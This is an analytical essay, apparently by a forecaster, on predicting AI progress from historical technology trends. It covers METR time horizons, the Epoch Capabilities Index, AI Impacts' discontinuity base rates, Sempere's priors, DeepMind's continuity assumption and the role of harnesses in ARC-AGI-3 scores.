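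A hundred times as many attempts would cut the cost by 99% if *d* is 1, by 78% if it is 3 and by 37% if it is 10. If engineers make exponentially more attempts each year, cost falls exponentially, three times as fast at *d* = 1 as at *d* = 3. The model therefore accounts for both the steady trends and the differences in their speed. Singh and colleagues suggest that it may also explain how fast software improves, since programmers divide programs into modules that they can change separately.

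Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt added a second characteristic in "Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation" (2020), the need for customisation. A factory can make millions of identical solar modules, and every improvement applies to all of them. A nuclear plant is a complex system that builders must adapt to the site and local regulations, so lessons from one plant carry over less well to the next. Wind turbines fall between the two. A forecaster can use the scheme to classify a technology from its design, before any cost data exist. However, the opposite cost trends of solar and nuclear power were already well known when Malhotra and Schmidt devised it, so a proper test would classify technologies now and compare their costs in ten or twenty years.

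AI is difficult to place on either scale. A trained model is perfectly standardised, because a company can copy it exactly, but installing it in a hospital may take a lot of customisation. Malhotra and Schmidt's scheme would therefore suggest that the cost of running a given model can fall quickly while the cost of fitting it into an organisation falls slowly. The main assumption of McNerney's model, that developers replace parts at random, fails for neural networks, because training calculates how to adjust billions of numbers together to reduce errors. McNerney's model would otherwise imply very slow improvement, since almost every part of a neural network affects many others.

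### The pace of METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so its growth rate can represent AI in a taxonomy that sorts technologies by speed of improvement. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises faster and faster until it reaches infinity at a definite date.

The estimated speed depends on which models and tasks the analyst includes. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It re-tested 14 models and kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

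| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The new tasks made recent progress look faster because they lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4, for example, fell by 57%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Growth in the estimates still sped up after 2023 on both sets of tasks, so the new tasks don't fully explain the acceleration.

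In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not by much. Someone classifying AI's speed then would have chosen a slower class than the January 2026 table suggests.

These growth rates seem to put AI among the fastest technologies ever measured, but the comparison is shaky because it depends on the unit. A 17-fold increase in the length of tasks is a different kind of change from a 17-fold fall in cost. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI rises with the time people need to do it. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people about two minutes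 and those that take 30, and rises fairly steadily outside that range. It is therefore much easier for a developer to extend the length of tasks an AI can do from three minutes to half an hour than from half an hour to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some of the speed-up since 2024 may come from models crossing this easy stretch, but that can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of an hour. From there to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. That is slower than the 89 days estimated for the whole period since 2024, but much faster than the long-run 197 days.

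### A hindcast from January 2026

METR published the table on 29 January 2026, one week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The leading model in the table was Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes. A forecaster could have extended each of the three trends from that point:

horizon = 320 minutes × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

By 5 February, 73 days had passed. The table also gives forecasts for the end of March, the month in which METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

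| Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Forecast for 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 9.4 hours | 14.4 hours |
| 130.8 days | 7.9 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 196.5 days | 6.9 hours | 8.3 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12.0 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The fastest trend came closest both times but was still too slow. This favours forecasting from the shortest record, the opposite of what Farmer and Lafond found for costs.

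The February result on its own is a weak test. METR's 95% range for the starting model, Opus 4.5, ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which includes the 719 minutes it later reported for Opus 4.6. Between the two estimates, on 3 March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent horizons by making the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered them by up to 20% (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). The starting figure of 320 minutes is from before the correction, and the 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 is from after it.

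The forecast looks worse when both models are measured with the same method. Aigazine reported that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 before the correction was about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to nearly 98. That is 54% above the fastest forecast, compared with 27% in the table. If the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 by the full 20%, the fastest trend would have given only about 7.6 hours, and the corrected estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would have exceeded it by 59%.

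The choice of model matters even more. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, and Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, lists GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon as 6.5 hours. If it had been the only model released that day, the slowest trend would have looked most accurate. Opus 4.6 is the right comparison because METR's trend is supposed to follow the leading models. However, a series of records depends on a few exceptional results.

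The random-walk formula can be used to estimate how large an error to expect. In the January table, four models set successive records during 2025, at 60, 121, 214 and 320 minutes. Treating their progress as a random walk and adjusting for the uneven gaps between releases gives a median forecast of about 8.3 hours for 5 February, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 5.5 to 12.6 hours. All three forecasts and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 lie inside that range. The true uncertainty is larger because the calculation uses only three changes between records.

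Mythos Preview is somewhat better evidence because it came later, when the forecasts had moved further apart. The slowest trend gives about half of METR's minimum for the model. But that minimum was at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and the model again came from Anthropic.

Another AI forecast also proved too low. Some researchers measure time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out a chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning steps. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, months after that data ended, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, already above the forecast for 2028.

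### How much the estimates depend on the method

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how sensitive a single horizon can be. METR recalculated its result in several reasonable ways.

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10 to 11 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | About 8½ h, very uncertain |
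| Use a different curve for success against length | As low as about 8 h |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |

Turning failures on very short tasks into successes lowers the estimate because it makes the fitted curve steeper. Under the usual curve, success on these tasks is almost certain, so a few careless failures flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve also falls more slowly at the long end, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

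The last row depends on a few tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in between none and half of its attempts at four public machine-learning research tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in nearly all of its attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the results were probably genuine. Without the public tasks, however, the February estimate would have been closest to the slowest of the three forecasts.

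The time people need for the tasks is also uncertain. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set had human timings, and METR's staff or outside experts estimated the rest. METR calculated that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. People probably overestimated the tasks listed as longest by the most, which would exaggerate the horizons of the best models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that METR also underestimates horizons by using only the times of people who succeeded. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

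Growth rates are more robust than the horizons themselves. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then underestimate the times for long tasks more than for short ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

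The set of tasks also changes as models become too capable for it. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that the best models had nearly exhausted even the expanded set. A trend measured across several sets of tasks partly reflects the differences between those sets.

Other fields give a rough check on whether the speed is peculiar to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. But these fields all have clear right answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside AI companies is messier and progress there is much slower. He cites OpenAI data in which the length of internal research tasks that its models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October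 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest.

Naam's evidence is closer to what an employer would want to know, but it is not a clean measure of capability, because staff choose which tasks to give the models. If they hand over messier work as the models improve, the measured horizon can stay almost flat while the models become more useful. Five months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate. METR's doubling times probably apply to well-defined tasks that a computer can score, and nobody seems to have a comparable long series for other tasks yet.

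### Changes of slope in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI provides a second long series, with a different unit. Its best score rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, so steady progress appears as a straight line on this scale. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up", Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

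GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Extending the faster pace from GPT-5 gives 166 for Astra's release date, while the earlier pace gives about 158. The faster pace was again much more accurate, and this time it was off by only one point. The comparison is not a strict hindcast, because Epoch estimated the faster pace from data up to December 2025, after GPT-5's release. Claude Fable 5.2 later set a record of 174, which looks like another acceleration, since 7 more points would have taken more than five months at 15 points a year. But Epoch changed its calculation method during 2026, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable.

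Improvement in Anthropic's models may have sped up more than improvement at the public frontier. METR investigated the company's research for eleven weeks and reported its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

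The forecast depends heavily on whether this is a new speed or a single jump. Zvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could fit one jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The unreleased models do strengthen the case for a new speed, if the analyst dates every model the same way. Companies release models some time after training them, so dating the old models by release and the new ones by the end of training would make progress look faster than it was.

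The first few months could not show whether progress had jumped once or sped up. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year. If it jumped by 5 points and then returned to the old pace, it would gain 10 points in six months. If it instead grew at 1.9 times the old pace, it would gain 9.5 points, and the difference would be far too small to notice. The gains would be 15 and 19 points after one year, and 25 and 38 after two. A forecaster who had to decide at six months could reasonably give weight to both explanations, and would need to revise the weights as each new model arrived.

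## Sudden jumps and how often they occur

Early data can leave a forecaster unsure whether a technology has jumped once or started to improve faster. Knowing how often other technologies have jumped may help. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, searched for sudden progress in ships, bridges, explosives and many other technologies, hoping to get a base rate for AI. They published the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

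### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new product takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five of those years have actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general,

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

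For an exponential trend, the calculation uses the logarithms of the values, and the rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. If the measure in the example had been growing by a third of a percent a year, the same jump would count as 81 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of at least 100 years large.

Several steps in AI Impacts' investigation relied on judgement. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers decided for each point whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and when it began. They generally treated a burst of faster progress as a new trend only from its third point. They did not test points with fewer than two earlier ones, because there was no trend to depart from. One researcher then judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did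 "robust".

The choice of curve can greatly change how large a jump appears. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the size of Royal Navy warships. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbola would have reached infinity about 11 to 13 years after the ship was built, so even a far larger ship could not have been much further ahead of it.

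Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes large ones almost impossible for technologies that improve fast. If a measure grows by 1% a year, a 100-year jump multiplies it by 2.7. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so even a ten-year jump would take 30 extra doublings. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would have to reach tasks that take a person more than eight million working years. An AI system could surprise everyone and still fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold. For a fast technology, a forecaster would do better to compare a jump with the usual size of its yearly shocks, as Farmer and Lafond's cost model allows.

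### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, because earlier progress was often too irregular or too poorly recorded to show that a jump clearly departed from it. Ten events caused large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

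The first nuclear weapons caused one of the biggest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace suggests this may have happened because physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, because the American government spent far more on the project than anyone had spent on explosives before, and because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. However, the cost of a given amount of explosive power did not clearly fall.

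The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Ships had held the speed record for the crossing, and the fastest liners had slowly been getting faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough to compete. The first one to make the crossing non-stop flew at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

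The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957, equal to about 500 years of progress in the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic. An unpowered missile must travel extremely fast to get that far. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and would eventually be fast enough to cross. Forecasters could not have predicted it from the record for crossing the Atlantic or from a base rate. The best forecast would have used the speed trend of rockets, a rival technology that could not yet make the crossing.

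AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it describes the 32% as at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. The figure also covers long stretches of history. In any one year, a trend had on average a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump, so a forecaster looking ten years ahead would start from about 1%. Yet such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. They often marked the start of faster growth, so a forecaster who sees one has some reason to expect more rapid progress.

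### Image recognition and chess

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. The first is the ImageNet competition, which a deep neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses an error rate of 16.4%, which AlexNet achieved without extra training data. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%, a fall of 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet reduced the error rate by another 9.4 points a year later. At the earlier pace this would have taken almost four years, so the discontinuity was about three years.

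That figure assumes that error rates fall in a straight line, which AI Impacts considers unlikely because going from 50% to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. Using the logarithm of the error rate gives a jump of four years, and using its reciprocal gives six. Only two competitions came before AlexNet, which is the minimum the method allows and too few to show which curve was right. These figures also don't measure AlexNet's importance as the start of a new paradigm.

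The second AI trend is the strength of the best chess program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. Progress was so smooth that a point in 2008 stood out to Grace because it was four years ahead of the trend.

The two smooth trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, are weak evidence about AI as a whole. If a third of all AI trends contained a large jump, two chosen at random would both be smooth almost half the time. Each also measures a narrow ability, and both had been changing so quickly that a jump equal to a century of progress at the previous rate would have been very hard to achieve.

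### Which measures jump most

AI Impacts also classified the measures, which could in principle help a forecaster predict where jumps will occur. A product feature is a useful quality other than the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A technical feature is a basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a lamp. A product performance proxy measures something close to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The counts below include large jumps that were not robust.

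| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 0 |
| Other, such as total book production | 8 | 1 |

A plausible reason for the difference is that engineers can push one feature very far if they are willing to sacrifice others. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. But its shells were small, and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. A measure of overall performance would have counted these weaknesses. The first transatlantic telegraph was much faster than a ship only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived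 sooner by ship.

At first sight, the classes seem useful for prediction, because their outcomes differ. Predicting each trend's outcome from all the other 37 trends gives a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than giving every trend a 50% chance. Using only the other trends in the same class improves the score to about 0.20.

Many of the trends are closely related. Judging from the individual case studies, three of the 11 product features with large jumps are speeds across the Atlantic, and four are heights of buildings and other structures. Leaving out the tallest building and predicting it from the tallest structure is therefore hardly an independent test. The same problem affects the main result, since four of the ten large robust events come from the three Atlantic trends.

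The classification is also debatable. AI Impacts must have treated the speed of a transatlantic message as a feature, because that trend contained large jumps and none of the performance proxies did. But speed was arguably the telegraph's whole purpose. If the three Atlantic trends were counted as performance proxies instead, 8 of 13 product features and 3 of 9 performance proxies would have had large jumps, and the gap between the classes would be much smaller.

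Even without reclassifying anything, six trends are too few to show that performance proxies never jump. Of all 38 trends, 39% had jumps. If performance proxies jumped at that rate, a sample of six would contain no jumps about one time in twenty. The evidence for a difference between product and technical features is even weaker, and that difference could easily be chance.

For AI, the safest lesson is that single abilities are more likely to jump than broad measures. This would be a reason to trust the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index more than the trend in a single benchmark. A forecaster could reach the same conclusion without AI Impacts' classes, because averaging many scores smooths out jumps in any one of them.

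### A sample chosen for other reasons

Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by starting from a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's histories of technology, including candles, condoms, radar and roller coasters. For most of them he read the Wikipedia article and judged whether progress had ever been discontinuous. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which gives a prior of 24% for a big jump.

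Sempere guessed that only a third of these 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave 4 out of 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists and found seven technologies that Sempere had classed as having a big jump and that AI Impacts had also studied. Three of the seven had large robust discontinuities. That is fairly close to Sempere's guess of a third, though seven is a very small sample.

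Sempere thought that the 8% might be too low because the robustness rule excludes real jumps that were poorly recorded. His main example is the printing press, which AI Impacts did not count as a robust discontinuity, partly because the figures it had for book production come only every fifty or a hundred years.

His own list has the opposite weakness, since it includes jumps without saying exactly what jumped. Critics pointed out that the first aeroplanes went from no powered flight to some, but changed little that people cared about at the time. They also questioned the transistor, because the type that later made integrated circuits practical was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the growth of computing power per dollar hardly changed when it appeared. Any jump in the petroleum industry may have been in adoption, meaning how much oil people used, which often rises abruptly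 when a better product replaces a worse one.

To turn the prior into a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long the technologies had taken to reach their first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if later. The average was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance per year. Multiplying this by a 10% chance that the technology ever has a large robust jump (he rounded up from 8%) gives about 0.1% a year. AI Impacts' average is the same, though both figures are too rough for the match to mean much.

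For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to a 30% chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it has one, a 2% chance per year. Over ten years, the general prior implies a chance of about 1%, and the adjusted figures imply about 5.5%. Most of the forecast for AI therefore comes from the adjustment, which Sempere admitted he based on his experience as a forecaster rather than on a principled method.

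One reason he gave was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while the largest earlier language model had 17 billion. Others replied that its prediction error had fallen about as much as the trend in earlier models implied. If anything jumped, it was the amount OpenAI was willing to spend on a large model. But sudden increases in spending also contributed to some of the historical jumps AI Impacts found, including nuclear weapons, so forecasters can't dismiss jumps of this kind.

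One critic considered a government secretly spending a trillion dollars on an AI project when leading projects cost about $100 million. Although this would be a 10,000-fold increase in spending, the critic estimated that it would put the project less than four years ahead of the trend, because the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing so fast. It would be one of the most dramatic events in the history of technology, but too small for AI Impacts to count as a moderate discontinuity.

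### Whether a smooth chart is reassuring

Another objection was that the distinction is nearly useless for judging risk. With enough old records and possible measures to choose from, a historian can find a measure that rose smoothly through almost any upheaval. Deaths in a new epidemic also follow a smooth curve. The critic asked whether progress in large ships had looked continuous to the Japanese under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted contact with the outside world for more than two centuries. When American steamships arrived near Edo in 1853, the Japanese government faced the results of decades of gradual improvement all at once.

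Sempere replied that he had not been looking for ways to make progress seem smooth. For example, he had counted radar as a big jump because it improved so quickly during the Second World War, even though engineers improved it step by step.

The objection is nevertheless right that a smooth trend warns only people who follow the right measure and believe what it implies. A ministry that first looks at AI when it causes a crisis will experience a jump even if the trend was smooth. But the base rate can still help a forecaster who already follows the trend and wants to know how likely it is to break. AI Impacts' figures bear only on forecasts of capability, not on forecasts of when governments will notice it.

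Critics also argued that the prior for a jump at any time in AI's history is much too high for a jump at one particular moment. People who worry about discontinuities are often concerned about one at the point where AI reaches roughly human-level ability. A 24% chance of a big jump somewhere along the way is compatible with a chance of 5% or less at that point. On the other hand, the AI Impacts researcher noted that AI is a broad field, and a field with more branches has more places for a jump to occur, though a jump in one branch may not matter much to the rest.

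### Google DeepMind's argument for continuity

The base rate has influenced Google DeepMind's safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out the company's strategy for preventing severe harm from AGI. The strategy assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers add computation, data and research effort. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without guarding against arbitrarily powerful systems from the start.

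They assume that progress is continuous relative to these inputs, not relative to time. If AI systems began to do much of the research, capabilities could rise sharply within months and still be continuous in this sense, because research effort would have risen sharply too.

Shah and colleagues argue that jumps should be rare when many people are working hard to improve something. Researchers divide the work into many smaller problems. If the parts depend on each other, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace each other, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and surprises in them partly cancel out. With 25 equally important parts, a ten-year jump in one would move the total forward by only about five months. Researchers also tend to make the easiest large gains first, which leaves fewer for later.

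They then check this reasoning against AI Impacts' investigation and conclude that large jumps in highly optimised fields are rare. The historical cases only partly support this conclusion. Many of the trends tracked features that few people were trying to maximise, and Grace left open whether more effort makes jumps less likely. AI Impacts also measured progress against time rather than spending. In the case of nuclear weapons, spending on explosives research had risen sharply, so part of the 7,000-year jump might disappear if progress were plotted against spending. That would make DeepMind's assumption safer than the base rate implies, but nobody has recalculated the 38 trends in this way.

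The more relevant evidence comes from AI itself. Shah and colleagues cite a study by David Owen (2024) that predicted average scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in training computation, with errors of at most 20 percentage points. Scores on individual tasks were much less predictable. Even so, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which performance went from guessing to more than 90% correct between one model and the next, and the two they describe both involved about ten times as much computation as the previous model. Some apparent jumps also came from strict scoring. If a test gives credit only for completely correct answers, models can improve steadily for years before their scores rise.

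DeepMind's plan can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could fail if a new paradigm progressed at a completely different rate, or if someone outside the laboratory found a new way of using an existing model that greatly increased what it could do. In the second case, everyone with access to the model would suddenly have capabilities that its developer had never tested.

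### The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026

A benchmark released in March 2026 soon produced what looked like a sudden jump. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with first-time human players. People could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.5%.

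Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

AI Impacts' method can hardly be applied to the first of these scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records a preview of the benchmark in July 2025, but the preview cannot supply an earlier trend. It had only six games and ranked players mainly by how many levels they completed, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The comparable record therefore starts in March 2026, and Opus 5 was the first of the three models with two earlier data points for a trend line.

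By September a forecaster could draw a trend from the March score to Opus 5's score and calculate how far ahead of that trend Astra was. The table shows this gap on three scales. It also includes Astra's best result, 99.9%, which can't be fairly compared with the earlier scores because it used different supporting software.

| Scale for the trend | Astra at 62.7% | Astra at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 3 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
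| Logarithm of the score | 3 weeks behind | About on trend |
| Logarithm of the odds | About on trend | 5 to 6 months ahead |

No version comes close to ten years. On the fairer comparison, Astra was ahead of the trend only if the trend is a straight line, which is unlikely for a percentage that starts near zero. Opus 5 was more surprising, coming perhaps a year ahead of a straight line through the March score and Sol's. But each of these trends is based on two or three scores from less than six months, so the robustness rule would exclude any jump they showed.

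The result depends even more on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information the model retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets each model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning setting turned off, but only 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

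OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but it had changed only the model's settings.

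Much of the apparent jump disappears if the old and new models both get better harnesses (the software around a model). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. However, Opus 5, which had scored only 30.2% with ARC Prize's harness, cleared every level with one that Nvidia built. The model had been capable of far more than its official score suggested, which is the kind of surprise Shah and colleagues had warned about.

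The games also have a threshold, much as an aeroplane needed a certain range to cross the Atlantic. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to solve games but need many more actions than people. A small improvement in working out the rules, or in remembering them, can therefore turn a score near zero into a high one. ARC Prize had designed the games around what AI could not yet do, so scores on them were more likely to rise steeply than scores on a test chosen at random.

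Broader measures showed no comparable jump. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra was within a point of the recent trend. A forecaster who extended that trend would have been nearly right about Astra's general ability, but could not have known that its ARC-AGI-3 score would be twice that of the best model in July.

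## Classes drawn from resemblance to past technologies

Counting jumps requires measuring dozens of trends. Many people who forecast AI from history use a simpler method and pick one past technology that AI seems to resemble. The comparison can suggest whether progress will be gradual or sudden, public or secret. But many technologies resemble AI in some way, and they developed very differently from one another.

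### Sempere's genres

Sempere used his histories of technology to describe several ways AGI might develop. He did not say how to tell them apart early, so the signs in the last column are inferences from his cases.

| Genre | Past examples | Forecast for AI | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Perpetual motion machines | AGI never arrives, whatever developers spend | Theory sets a limit, and progress stops near it |
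| Possible but not practised | Flying cars | Working systems exist, but hardly anyone uses them | Products stay on sale for years with few buyers |
| Gradual | Contact lenses, weather forecasts | AGI has no clear arrival date | Quality and use rise together |
| Gradual, then suddenly useful | Speech recognition, machine translation | Decades of slow progress end in a rush of users | Specialists use the tool and correct its mistakes while the public ignores it |
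| Developed in secret | The iPhone, nuclear bombs | One project reveals a system far ahead of its rivals | Researchers stop publishing while spending and hiring rise |

A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody has found a comparable law that rules out AGI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the strongest doubts about AGI to philosophers such as John Searle and Colin McGinn, who argued in the 1980s that nobody understood intelligence or consciousness well enough to build either from scratch. Even if these philosophers were right that a machine cannot truly think, it could still do the work that capability forecasts try to predict.

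Weather forecasts improved so gradually that Sempere could not say when they became good. The Times printed the first daily forecasts in 1861, and by the following April newspapers were making fun of them. In 1950 the ENIAC computer produced a fairly accurate 24-hour forecast, but the calculation took about 24 hours. If AI develops in this way, no single year will mark the arrival of AGI, and forecasters would do better to predict specific abilities.

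The point at which speech recognition would become useful to most people was hard to see in advance. An IBM machine understood 16 spoken words in 1962, and a Carnegie Mellon University system understood 1,011 in 1976. Despite this 63-fold increase, most people had no use for the technology until phone assistants appeared in the 2010s. Vocabulary was the obvious measure of progress, but it did not show how many errors people would tolerate.

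Secret projects leave some traces. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and were already discussing a bomb in 1939, before governments restricted the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he warned Stalin. He correctly inferred that a project existed, but he could not tell from the missing papers how close it was to success.

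The length of a nuclear programme is not much help either. Leaving out six countries with uncertain histories, Sempere found that successful programmes took 14 years on average (standard deviation 13) and failed ones lasted 20 (standard deviation 11). With so few countries, that difference could easily be due to chance.

AI already fits several genres at once. Its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen fairly steadily, the number of ChatGPT users grew rapidly, and companies keep their newest models private for months. AI can fit several genres because they describe different things. "Impossible" is about physics, "not practised" is about adoption, and "secret" is about who can see the progress. Forecasters who argue over which single genre AI belongs to may be conflating separate questions.

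### What became of text generation

Sempere also sorted technologies by maturity. His middle group contained technologies that were making progress but had not become mainstream. He put text generation there around 2020, along with virtual reality, solar sails, self-driving vehicles, space tourism and prediction systems such as betting markets. He called GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, impressive but not perfect.

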